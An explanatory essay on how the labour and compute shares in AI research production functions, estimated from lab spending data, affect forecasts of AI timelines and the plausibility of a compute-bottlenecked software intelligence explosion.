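# How the Shares of Labour, Capital and Compute in AI Research Affect Forecasts of AI Timelines

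## The question and the basic model of AI research

AI research uses labour and computing power ("compute") to produce better AI systems. Researchers at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic think up changes to algorithms, training data and code, and run experiments on large numbers of chips to find out which changes help. Economists have long described such research with simple equations that relate inputs to progress. AI forecasters have borrowed those equations to predict how fast AI will advance once AI systems do much of the research themselves. Their forecasts depend heavily on the weights, which economists call shares, that the equations give to labour and compute.

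Suppose a lab's research labour rose tenfold because AI systems did the work, while its stock of chips grew no faster than before. How much sooner would the lab reach a milestone such as an AI system that can do any desk job as well as a person? How much sooner would it get there if research labour rose a thousandfold?

Both multiples have some basis in measurement. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of the company's own research staff, AI agents in mid-August 2026 ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total was smaller than the humans'. But an agent's workday is worth less than a researcher's. People still set the priorities, and they stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

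The thousandfold case comes from a calculation in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10^13 tokens (word fragments) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Counting 500,000 tokens as a day's work for one researcher gives 20 million researcher-days per day, with a stated uncertainty of a factor of ten either way. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers, so even the low end, 2 million, is an increase of several hundredfold or more. The calculation assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than today's systems. It also counts all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, including the part that now serves customers.

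### Labour, capital and three uses of compute

Research labour, written L, is the thinking work that people, or AI systems replacing them, do on AI research. AI systems that do this work are hard to classify, because they supply labour but use the lab's chip time. Compute, the lab's other main input, is a form of physical capital. Physical capital also includes buildings, power plants, chip factories and, in the wider economy, every other machine used in production, but models of a single lab mostly include only the chips.

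A lab can put a chip to work in several ways, of which three matter most here:

- **Final training** produces the model that the lab releases. More of it makes that model more capable even if nobody has a new idea.
- **Experiments** test ideas, usually at smaller scale, before the lab commits to a final run. Experimental compute, written K, is an input to research.
- **Running AI researchers** also feeds research, but as labour. Doubling this compute doubles the number of AI researchers at work.

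*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' spending on research and development compute with the estimated cost of the training runs behind their released models. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, both Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Experiments' share of actual computation is probably somewhat lower than their share of spending, because they tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

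Much less is public about the compute that runs AI researchers. OpenAI stated in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for coding by its own models had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must therefore have started at 1% or less. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote OpenAI's figure in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, but found no public data on the share's present level. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a group of researchers and forecasters predict that the leading company in 2027 will use 5–10% of its compute to run AI researchers, 35% for their experiments and 20% to generate synthetic data. Synthetic data does not fit neatly into any of the three uses.

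The word "compute" is ambiguous on its own. "Compute will triple next year" could mean that the next model gets three times the training, that researchers can test three times as many ideas, or that three times as many AI researchers can work at once, and each has a different effect on the date of a milestone. Narrower terms can be ambiguous too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI spending, drew on press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on "training compute" in 2024, about six times what Denain and Wu attribute to final training runs. "Inference compute" can mean serving customers or running AI researchers. "Capital" is even more ambiguous, since it may mean experimental chips in a paper about a lab but means every machine in the country in a paper about national growth.

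A lab that moves chips from experiments to running AI researchers raises L but lowers K, so the thousandfold rise in labour means fewer experiments unless the chips come from elsewhere.

### From inputs to research effort

A production function is a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs. For AI research, the output is research effort, R, an index of everything that goes into improving the software. Nobody observes R directly. It combines hours of thought and hours of chip time, which have no common unit, into a single number.

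The output elasticity of an input is the percentage rise in output when that input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. The elasticity of R with respect to L is ∂log R / ∂log L, the slope of R against L on logarithmic axes. In practice, the other inputs are hard to hold fixed. For example, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments each in August 2026 than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but their use of coding agents and the company's compute had both risen, so it is impossible to tell from these figures alone which caused the increase.

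The simplest production function that forecasters use is the Cobb-Douglas function:

R = L^s × K^(1−s)

Here s, the labour share, and 1 − s, the compute share, are the output elasticities of the two inputs. In this function they stay constant whatever the ratio of labour to compute. Under certain conditions s also equals labour's share of research spending, which most people use to estimate it.

If labour's share s is 0.5 and experimental compute does not change, a 1% rise in labour raises research effort by about 0.5%. A tenfold rise multiplies effort by 10^0.5, or about 3.2, and a thousandfold rise multiplies it by about 32. The two factors are about 2 and 8 with s = 0.3, and about 5 and 126 with s = 0.7. The choice between 0.3 and 0.7 hardly matters for small changes in labour, but after a thousandfold rise, effort is about 16 times higher with s = 0.7 than with s = 0.3.

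In a Cobb-Douglas function, neither input sets a ceiling on output, so enough labour can always make up for a shortage of compute. This may not hold in real research, where a million researchers might all have to wait for the same experiment, and other production functions allow for that possibility. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that anyone knows the true shape of the function, since it depends on how much extra intelligence helps research and on how AI systems differ from people. They argue that the elasticity at today's mix of inputs is enough to test whether AI progress is now speeding up further AI progress. Forecasting the thousandfold case also requires knowing how the elasticity behaves far from that mix.

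### From research effort to better software

The software level, written A, is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. It rises with better algorithms and better data. One way to measure it is to fix a level of performance and track how much the training compute needed to reach it falls. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026, so on this measure A rose 700-fold in seven years.

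Effective compute is training compute multiplied by A, the software level, and many forecasts define a milestone as some amount of it. If training compute grows fourfold in a year and A grows threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold. Automating research labour directly speeds up only the growth in A. Multiplying the two is also an assumption. Cunningham and colleagues accept evidence that many past algorithmic advances helped mainly in very large training runs. If that holds for future advances, better software would eventually stop helping a lab whose training compute did not grow.

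The equation that links effort to software comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 as a model of technological progress in general:

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

The left side is the rate at which the software level rises. The equation omits a constant that sets the units because it does not affect the argument. Jones's original uses labour where this version uses R. Cunningham and colleagues make the same substitution when they fit their model to data, and they note that it assumes every research input interacts in the same way with the progress already made.

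The duplication exponent λ describes how the speed of progress depends on the amount of research effort at a given moment. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls it the "stepping-on-toes effect", because researchers working at the same time partly repeat each other's work and get in each other's way. Doubling effort doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5.

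The difficulty exponent β concerns what happens as progress accumulates. Ord's name for this is the "fishing-out effect", since researchers catch the easy ideas first. Its meaning is clearest after dividing both sides of the equation by A, which gives the proportional growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = R^λ / A^β

If β were zero, constant effort would produce steady exponential growth indefinitely. If β is 1, each doubling of the software level halves the growth rate that the same effort can sustain. In most fields that economists have studied, β appears to be well above zero. Chan and colleagues point to computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where maintaining the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. The ratio λ/β, called the return to research, compares the two exponents, and estimates of it for AI vary considerably.

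The model gives a first, very artificial answer to the opening question. Suppose that effort would otherwise have stayed constant and that a certain software level was ten years away. Solving the equation shows that permanently multiplying effort by some factor divides the waiting time by that factor to the power λ, whatever β is. With s = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, multiplying labour by ten cuts the wait from ten years to 5.6, and multiplying it by a thousand cuts the wait to 1.8. Real forecasts are more complicated because effort was already growing, training compute grows alongside it, and better software makes the AI researchers themselves better or more numerous.

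### Hardware from outside, or hardware that output pays for

One approach is to write down a research production function, take hardware growth as given (often zero) and ask how software progress responds when AI adds to research labour. In the simple version in Ord's paper, the amount of AI labour equals the compute that runs the AI researchers multiplied by their computational efficiency, A, so software improvements let the same chips supply more labour. With AI labour as the only input, the exponent on A in the Jones equation becomes 1 + λ − β, and growth accelerates when λ is larger than β. This self-sustaining acceleration on fixed hardware is called a software intelligence explosion. If experiments also matter, and the production function is Cobb-Douglas with fixed experimental compute, the exponent is 1 + sλ − β, so a smaller labour share s makes acceleration harder to reach.

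The other approach is a growth model, in which output pays for more capital. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the economics. People invest part of what the economy produces, so machines accumulate as output grows, but the supply of human labour does not grow in this way. If machines can do the work of people, more machines yield more output, which pays for still more machines. The review treats automating production separately from automating research because the two can have quite different effects on growth. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines them in a model where progress in one research sector helps the others and rising output funds more research. Cunningham and colleagues point out that "output" can be the revenue of one AI company as well as a country's GDP. The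 company buys chips with what it earns, although investors' expectations currently finance much of that spending.

If hardware is fixed, a large compute share slows progress because research depends more on the scarce input. If output buys hardware, a larger share can also strengthen the economic loop, in which growth feeds back into research. A lab can use better software almost at once, while new chips and data centres take years to build. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loop out of their main calculation partly because they expect it to be slower.

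Authors in both camps use the same letters for different things. The notation here stays the same throughout, and these are the clashes most likely to trip up a reader who turns to the originals:

- L is all research labour, human and AI. Chan and colleagues write E for it, and Cunningham and colleagues use L for humans only.
- K is experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues call that E and use K for the compute that runs AI researchers. In Trammell and Korinek, K is all physical capital.
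- A is the software level. In Trammell and Korinek it is often the productivity of capital.
- r is the return to research, λ/β, as in Chan and colleagues. Ord uses r for 1 + λ − β. Both versions pass 1 at the same point, where λ equals β, but with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3 the ratio is 2 and Ord's r is 1.3.

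## What the labour share and the compute share measure

Most forecasters estimate the exponent s from labour's share of a research budget. AI labs only partly meet the conditions under which this method is valid, and the estimate depends considerably on which budget items forecasters count.

The share of research tasks that AI can do is different from labour's share of spending. Suppose a lab spends 40% of its budget on researchers, who spend 60% of their hours writing code, and AI takes over all the coding. Labour's share of spending was 40% before the change, and AI now does 60% of the human tasks, measured in hours. Neither figure is by definition the exponent, which is the percentage rise in research effort from 1% more labour. OpenAI sorted its researchers' use of coding agents into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating results, and found that high-level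 planning was still a minimal fraction of the agents' output. These data show where the agents work, but the exponent can't be calculated from them.

It is also hard to estimate s from the history of the leading labs, because their labour and compute grew together. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that each year staff at these labs grew two- to threefold and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. If labour and compute both triple, research effort triples whatever the value of s. Economists have estimated exponents statistically in computer vision, but the main evidence for today's labs is their spending.

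### From a budget to an exponent

Cunningham and colleagues set out the link between spending and elasticity for any number of inputs. With two inputs it goes as follows. A lab pays w for a unit of labour and c for a unit of experimental compute, and it wants to reach some level of research effort as cheaply as possible. At the cheapest mix, the last dollar spent on labour adds as much effort as the last dollar spent on compute. Otherwise the lab could move a dollar from one to the other and get more effort for the same money. So

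(∂R/∂L) / w = (∂R/∂K) / c

Let μ be the cost of one more unit of effort. The condition becomes

w = μ × ∂R/∂L  and  c = μ × ∂R/∂K

Multiplying the first equation by L and the second by K gives total spending on each input. The elasticity of effort with respect to labour, ε_L, is (∂R/∂L) × (L/R), and ε_K is the same thing for compute, so

wL = μR × ε_L  and  cK = μR × ε_K

The term μR cancels when one divides spending on labour by total spending:

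wL / (wL + cK) = ε_L / (ε_L + ε_K)

The spending share therefore gives the relative size of the two elasticities. To get their absolute size, we must also assume constant returns to scale, which means that doubling both inputs doubles research effort. By Euler's theorem, the two elasticities then add up to 1, so labour's share of spending equals ε_L, which is s.

In 2024, for example, OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and about $1 billion on research compute, according to The Information, a technology news site. One per cent more staff would have cost $7 million, and 1% more compute $10 million. If an extra dollar would have raised research effort equally whether spent on staff or compute, the effects of these two increases would have been in the ratio 7 to 10. Increasing both by 1% raises research effort by 1%, so the extra staff would have added 7/17 of 1%, or about 0.41%, which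 makes s about 0.41.

Cunningham and colleagues treat constant returns as a choice of units. Nobody observes research effort, R, so one can define it to double when both inputs double. The duplication exponent λ then accounts for any wasted effort, such as when researchers get in each other's way. Under this definition, s measures labour's effect on research effort, and it overstates labour's effect on the speed of progress whenever λ is below 1. With s = 0.41 and λ = 0.5, a tenfold increase in labour raises effort 2.6-fold but speed only 1.6-fold.

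### Testing the conditions

The derivation assumes that a lab can buy as much compute as it wants at the going price, but Anthropic, at least, has not been able to. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the company told prospective shareholders in 2026 that customers had consistently wanted more than its chips could supply. Anthropic orders capacity 12–18 months ahead, and when demand exceeds that capacity it buys short-term compute, which typically costs more per unit. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that these purchases turned a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter into a loss in the third.

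When chips are scarce, the most a lab would pay for one more chip is higher than the average price in its accounts. The derivation requires the higher figure. If that was twice the average price at OpenAI in 2024, the $1 billion of research compute should count as $2 billion, and s falls from 0.41 to 0.26. At three times the average price, s falls to 0.19.

Research compute could plausibly be worth two or three times what it costs. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and took in $16.3 billion of revenue, nearly $7 for every dollar spent. It runs all its chips as one pool, so a chip that runs an experiment could have served customers instead. The $7 is an average, and an additional chip would probably have earned less, since some of the revenue goes to partners and the most eager customers presumably get served first. Still, Anthropic kept most of its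 chips on research and internal work, which suggests that it valued them there at well above cost. When chips are scarce in this way, labour's share of spending overstates its exponent.

Competition for talent need not distort the calculation, even when it inflates pay. A lab that can hire as many researchers as it likes at the market rate will stop when the last one is just worth the pay. The wage bill becomes misleading when a lab's own hiring pushes pay up. For example, if a lab with 1,000 researchers at $1 million each must offer $1.1 million to attract another 100, and must then match that offer for everyone, the new hires cost it $210 million, or $2.1 million each. A sensible lab stops hiring well before the last researcher is worth only $1.1 million, so its wage bill understates labour's exponent. Rapid growth has a similar effect, because existing staff must spend time recruiting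 and training newcomers. But if a lab pays people partly to keep them away from rivals, its wage bill overstates the exponent, because some of that pay does not buy research.

Labs also have to set budgets before they know what will work. Cunningham and colleagues accept that a lab may not minimise its costs. If it doesn't, its spending shares reflect what its managers believe an extra researcher or chip is worth. Those beliefs are still useful evidence, since managers know far more about their own research than outsiders do, but they can be out of date. At the start of 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI made only modest use of coding agents, and by mid-August agents were part of the daily work. A lab that ordered chips in 2025 for delivery in 2026 had to guess how much that use would grow.

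Existing contracts already largely fix some of next year's budget shares. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an analyst's profile of the company, puts the contractual payments due in the 12 months from 30 September 2026 at $69.8 billion. At the third quarter's rate, a year of compute and infrastructure costs about $39 billion. Much of the new capacity will serve customers, but unless pay rises about as fast as these costs, staff will make up a smaller share of Anthropic's spending, regardless of how the value of research labour changes.

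The derivation does not assume a Cobb-Douglas function, so labour's spending share can give its elasticity at the lab's current mix of labour and compute for any elasticity of substitution, σ. The value of σ matters when the lab adds a lot of labour. If σ is 1, the share stays the same however much labour the lab adds, so 0.41 applies to a tenfold increase as well as to a 1% increase. If σ is below 1, labour's elasticity falls as labour becomes plentiful, so a tenfold increase has a smaller effect than the Cobb-Douglas formula gives. OpenAI expects something like this, and calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease.

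A cost-minimising lab with a Cobb-Douglas production function would keep its spending shares constant even as prices changed, so spending data can provide a rough check on whether that function fits. Anthropic's total compute bill was 4.8 times as high in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, and its personnel costs were 3.5 times as high, so personnel fell from about 19% of the two combined to about 15%. But the compute bill includes the cost of serving customers, which may account for the entire fall.

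### What AI labs spend

OpenAI's labour share of 0.41 depends on what The Information's sources meant by "research compute". Denain and Wu's March 2026 breakdown for Epoch AI implies that OpenAI's research and development compute cost about $5 billion in 2024, of which about $4.5 billion went to work other than final training runs. If all $4.5 billion counts as experimental compute, OpenAI's labour share is 0.13.

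The salary figure is also uncertain, because it probably leaves out pay in shares, which can be a large part of staff costs. Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on about 5,300 people in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, and nearly two-thirds of this was stock. If OpenAI paid in the same proportions in 2024, its staff cost about $2 billion that year, and its labour share was 0.66 with $1 billion of compute or 0.30 with $4.5 billion. OpenAI's labour share for 2024 could therefore be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.66, depending on whether stock is counted as pay and which compute figure is used.

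Company filings are more reliable than press reports, but few of them separate spending on staff from spending on research compute. Epoch AI took both figures for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai from their share offering documents of January 2026. For Anthropic in 2025 it had only press reports, and estimated $4.1 billion for research compute and $2.9 billion for staff and all other costs together. The $2.9 billion now looks too low. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, based on a draft of the prospectus, gives operating expenses of $12.65 billion for 2025, of which $7.33 billion was compute and infrastructure, leaving $5.3 billion for everything else.

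Better figures are available for 2026. Subtracting the third quarter from TechRadar's nine-month total puts Anthropic's personnel costs at about $3.1 billion for the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use accounted for at least $5.93 billion of Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill over the same six months.

| Company and period | Staff | Research compute | Labour share |
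|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024, narrow definition of research compute | $0.7bn | $1.0bn | 0.41 |
| OpenAI, 2024, everything except final runs | $0.7bn | about $4.5bn | 0.13 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $72m | $183m | 0.28 |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $48m | $142m | 0.25 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | about $3.1bn | at least $5.9bn | 0.34 |

The labour shares in the last three rows have errors in both directions. They are too high because staff costs cover sales people and lawyers as well as researchers, and too low because compute includes final training runs. Removing final runs in the proportions that Denain and Wu estimate would raise Z.ai's share to about 0.31 and MiniMax's to about 0.30. Anthropic's share depends more on whether stock grants to staff are counted. Excluding them, and assuming the third quarter's proportions, lowers it from 0.34 to 0.16. The higher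 figure is more sensible because granting stock costs the existing owners something.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a similar, older estimate by Ben Cottier and others at Epoch AI, who in 2024 put researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. That cost includes the final training run, so this fraction is not quite s either.

OpenAI's 2024 figures are still the most often quoted, but they describe a much smaller company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled during 2025. Research and development used about half of that year's compute, a smaller fraction than in 2024, so the compute available for research grew less than fourfold. Labour's share may have risen or fallen, depending on how pay and chip prices changed.

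All of these numbers are well below the roughly 70% that William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, take from US research spending as a whole. The difference is unsurprising because the national total covers carmakers, drug companies, universities and much ordinary software development, where salaries are the main expense and few employers spend nearly as much on chips as an AI lab. An average over all fields may well suit questions about technology in general, but there is little reason to apply it to a lab that spends more on chips than on people.

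### Ten times the labour

The next table shows how these differences affect a forecast that uses the Cobb-Douglas function and holds experimental compute fixed. The values 0.12 and 0.35 appear in published timeline models.

| Labour share s | Source of the value | Research effort after tenfold labour | Labour needed to double effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | Timeline models, low value | 1.3 times | 323 times |
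| 0.35 | Timeline models, high value | 2.2 times | 7.2 times |
| 0.41 | OpenAI's reported spending, 2024 | 2.6 times | 5.4 times |
| 0.7 | US research spending | 5.0 times | 2.7 times |

For a tenfold increase in labour, s = 0.35 and s = 0.41 give much the same result, so the choice between them matters little. The low value of 0.12 gives a very different result. To double its research effort, a lab would need over 300 times as much labour with s = 0.12, but less than three times as much with s = 0.7. With s = 0.12, adding Chan and colleagues' low estimate of 2 million AI researchers to a company that now employs a few thousand people would only roughly double its research effort.

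The choice between the rows depends partly on what one thinks is scarce. If chips are worth several times their book price, a labour share of 0.34 or 0.41 falls to roughly 0.12 to 0.2. The share rises if the OpenAI figure leaves out pay in stock, or if hiring drives up wages.

### AI researchers on the compute bill

A company's accounts list staff and compute separately, but compute spending now includes some research labour, because labs use chips to run AI systems that do research. As AI does more of the research, labour's share can therefore appear to fall even though it is rising once the AI's work is counted.

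If a lab spends $40 million on researchers and $60 million on experiments, its labour share is 0.40. If it then adds $30 million of chip time to run coding agents and changes nothing else, researchers and agents together make up 54% of the $130 million budget. But researchers alone make up only 31%, so someone reading the accounts would conclude that labour matters less than before.

The share of OpenAI's research compute that goes to coding by its own models rose 100-fold in six months, which suggests that this problem has become serious very quickly. The share would be 10% by July 2026 if it started at 0.1%, and 50% if it started at 0.5%. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which announced this figure, also reports that the company's internal use of agents, measured in tokens, rose only about 22-fold over the same period. The two figures may cover different teams, since the announcement also mentions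 agents in sales, marketing and finance. Researchers may also have moved to larger models that need more computation for each token. In either case, a token count is a poor guide to what AI labour costs.

The cost of inference also depends on the price one uses. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000. Anthropic's personnel costs are about $5,000 per employee per working day. But a lab does not pay customer prices for its own models. Anthropic's serving costs were about 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, and at that ratio $600 of inference costs about $90 to supply. The $90 figure is right if the chips would otherwise be idle, but if customers are waiting to use them, the lab gives up revenue closer to $600.

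Cunningham and colleagues deal with the problem by giving human researchers, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI researchers separate shares of spending. They have no data on the third share, so they assume it is still small relative to the other two. The missing number is important because, in their model, the benefit to research from a more capable AI system is proportional to this share.

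The equality of spending share and exponent would be especially useful in a lab where AI did all the research labour. A chip costs the same whether it runs an experiment or an AI researcher, so s would equal the fraction of research chips running AI researchers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that 5–10% of compute will run AI researchers and 35% will run their experiments, which implies a labour share between 0.13 and 0.22, excluding human pay. Human researchers would still be drawing salaries in 2027, so the full share would be higher.

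Labs could also measure the elasticities without using prices. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying how much labour and compute research teams get, which would be expensive. They also suggest varying AI labour instead of human labour, which would cost less. Their cheapest proposal is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both.

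## Whether research labour can replace compute

A labour share of 0.34 or 0.41 describes a lab with its current mix of people and chips. If AI systems supplied a thousand times as much research labour, that share could fall substantially, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, determines how far.

### The elasticity of substitution

*Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) defines σ as the percentage rise in capital per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital. Suppose σ is 0.7 for a lab and research labour becomes ten times cheaper relative to compute. The lab will use 10^0.7, or about five, times as much labour per chip. Each unit of labour costs a tenth as much relative to compute, so spending on labour halves relative to spending on compute. Spending shares would stay constant only if σ were exactly 1, in which case the lab would use ten times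 as much labour per chip. If σ were 2, it would use a hundred times as much, and labour's share would rise.

The CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution") is a production function in which σ is the same at every mix of inputs:

R = [w × K^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

R, K and L are multiples of their present levels, so all three equal 1 today. The weight w is compute's share at today's mix (the same letter stood for the wage in the derivation from budgets). Differentiating gives labour's elasticity at any other mix:

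ε_L = (1 − w) × L^ρ / [w × K^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ]

Labour's share today equals 1 − w. If σ is 1, then ρ is 0 and every power of L and K in the formula equals 1, so labour's share stays constant, as in the Cobb-Douglas function. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks as L grows and labour's share falls towards zero. With equal weights and ρ = −0.2 (σ of about 0.83), the share drops from 50% to 39% after a tenfold rise in labour and to 20% after a thousandfold rise. With ρ = −0.4 (σ of about 0.71), it drops to 28% and then to 6%.

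Some models, such as the one in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), apply the same function to the separate tasks within research, with labour and experimental compute as the inputs.

### The ceiling

Suppose that ρ is negative, compute stays at its present level and labour grows without limit. L^ρ tends to zero, the labour term vanishes, and research effort approaches

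R_max = w^(1/ρ)

With w = 1/2 and ρ = −0.2, the exponent 1/ρ is −5, and the ceiling is 2^5, or 32. The lab's research effort could not exceed 32 times today's, however many researchers it had. The speed of software progress has the same ceiling if the duplication exponent λ is 1, but if λ is 0.5, the ceiling on speed is the square root of 32, or about 5.7. The figures below are for λ = 1, the value most people in this debate assume.

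| Compute's weight w | Ceiling at ρ = −0.1 | at ρ = −0.2 | at ρ = −0.4 | at ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 59,049 | 243 | 16 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 1,024 | 32 | 5.7 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 58 | 7.6 | 2.8 | 1.5 |

The weight w matters as much as σ. At ρ = −0.2, raising w from 1/2 to 2/3 lowers the ceiling from 32 to 7.6, almost as much as keeping the weights equal and lowering ρ to −0.4.

Most published ceilings assume that labour and compute have equal weights, but the labs' spending suggests that compute's weight, w, is larger. With ρ at −0.2, Anthropic's labour share of 0.34 implies a w of 0.66 and a ceiling of about 8. At the same ρ, the ceiling for OpenAI in 2024 is about 14 if its labour share was 0.41, but only 2 if it was 0.13.

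A ceiling affects a forecast only if the lab gets near it. With equal weights, research effort grows as follows:

| Increase in labour | ρ = 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.8 times | 2.4 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 10 times | 4.9 times |
| 100,000 times | 316 times | 20 times | 5.5 times |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 32 times | 5.7 times |

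The elasticity of substitution, σ, has little effect on predicted research output if labour increases tenfold, but if labour increases a thousandfold, predicted output is more than six times higher with ρ = 0 than with ρ = −0.4.

### The case for a bottleneck

Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion argue from three premises:

- Improving AI software takes experiments, because nobody can tell from theory alone which ideas will work.
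- Experiments take compute, and a lab cannot quickly get much more of it.
- Labour and compute are complements in AI research, roughly as labour and capital are in manufacturing.

If all three are true, extra research labour soon stops helping, even if very clever AI systems supply it. Ideas also get harder to find, so progress would slow again at a lab that has already made the best use of its chips.

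Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that labs are short of compute for experiments, not researchers. It quotes Sholto Douglas, who worked on Gemini as a researcher at Google DeepMind, and who guessed that the programme would go perhaps five times faster with ten times the compute. In a Cobb-Douglas function, that guess implies a compute share of about 0.7, close to what the labs' spending suggests. In a CES function with ρ = −0.2, it implies a weight of about 0.75, and even unlimited labour could then speed research up only about fourfold. But Douglas was guessing offhand in an interview, and some of the extra compute would presumably have gone to final training runs rather than experiments.

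Inference Magazine also argues that any lab with idle chips should hire more people, since chips cost billions and researchers are cheap by comparison. A well-run lab will therefore always be short of compute. This is probably right, but a lab that minimises its costs will also be short of good researchers, so a shortage of compute doesn't show that extra labour is worthless.

The magazine also claims that a lab should run no AI researchers until their ideas are better than those of its best people, because running AI researchers would take chips away from experiments. But research labour also includes writing and debugging experiments, which AI systems do as well, and OpenAI already runs its agents for more workdays than its research staff put in.

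The comparison with manufacturing comes from Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Epoch AI took a σ of 0.7 for American factories and concluded, without showing the calculation, that with complementarity that strong, a software-only acceleration would "fizzle out" before software efficiency had improved tenfold. A σ of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.43, which with equal weights limits research effort to about five times today's level.

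The figure of 0.7 is from Oberfield and Raval (2014), the working-paper version of the 2021 article. The published version gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7, which with equal weights puts the ceiling between 2 and 5. Oberfield and Raval used census data on more than 180,000 plants a year to compare plants in the same industry in high-wage and low-wage areas. Within a plant, σ was about 0.3 to 0.5. For manufacturing as a whole, σ is higher because when wages rise, customers also switch to goods from plants that use less labour.

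These estimates are careful, but they concern factory workers and machines, and Epoch AI acknowledged that it knew of no good estimate for AI research. It also pointed out that AI had seen both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress of any software field, with each increasing three to four times a year. Epoch AI's earlier post, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, had made a similar point about hardware and software improving together. These parallel trends suggest that compute matters to software progress, but as Epoch AI noted, they can't show how strongly compute and labour complement each other.

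The other evidence was that programmers had already automated much of their own work, first with software libraries and then with language models, yet science had not sped up dramatically. This evidence is weaker now, because that automation was slight by present standards. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026.

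The bottleneck also affects timeline forecasts. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* extrapolates AI's economic impact and puts the full automation of remote work about a decade away, but considers a slowdown more likely than not. Its author thinks much shorter timelines would require a sudden speed-up from software alone, and doubts this will happen, mainly because the need for experiments and real-world data would limit it.

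### Does the manufacturing estimate carry over?

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson of Forethought calls compute bottlenecks the best objection to a software intelligence explosion. Most of his replies dispute the premise that labour and compute are as complementary in AI research as labour and capital are in a factory.

One reply is that σ is higher in the long run. Most studies measure the effects soon after labour changes, while the stock of machines stays the same. If a factory suddenly doubles its workforce, people will get in each other's way at first, but managers can reorganise the work over time. Davidson cites a hypothesis of Charles Jones, the economist behind the basic research equation, that producers eventually invent methods suited to the inputs they have, which raises σ to 1. Millions of fast-thinking AI researchers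 might reorganise a lab in days or weeks.

But the manufacturing estimates are long-run estimates in one sense. Oberfield and Raval found that local wage differences were very persistent, with a correlation of 0.93 between 1990 and 2000, so plants in high-wage areas had many years to adjust. When they followed individual plants over time, the short-run elasticity was 0.21 and the long-run elasticity 0.34, still well below 1. They also considered the effect Jones describes, in which price changes lead people to invent new technology. In their model, this moves σ towards 1 but not past it. So Davidson has good grounds for a value of ρ closer to zero than −0.4, but not for assuming zero. New research methods also have to be tested, which uses scarce compute.

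In principle, labour could replace compute completely. Davidson mentions a thought experiment, which he credits to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which AI systems do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads and so run experiments without computers. He accepts that this is not feasible in practice. It would also use far more compute than it saved, because AI systems run on chips.

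Davidson also objects that studies of σ often cover changes of only about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Nobody has tested the CES function over such a range, and he thinks economists use it mainly because it is mathematically convenient. This is a strong reason to distrust any precise ceiling, but it doesn't support the optimists' view, because Cobb-Douglas is just as much of an extrapolation. The true σ could fall as labour becomes more plentiful, which would make the ceiling lower than the CES function implies.

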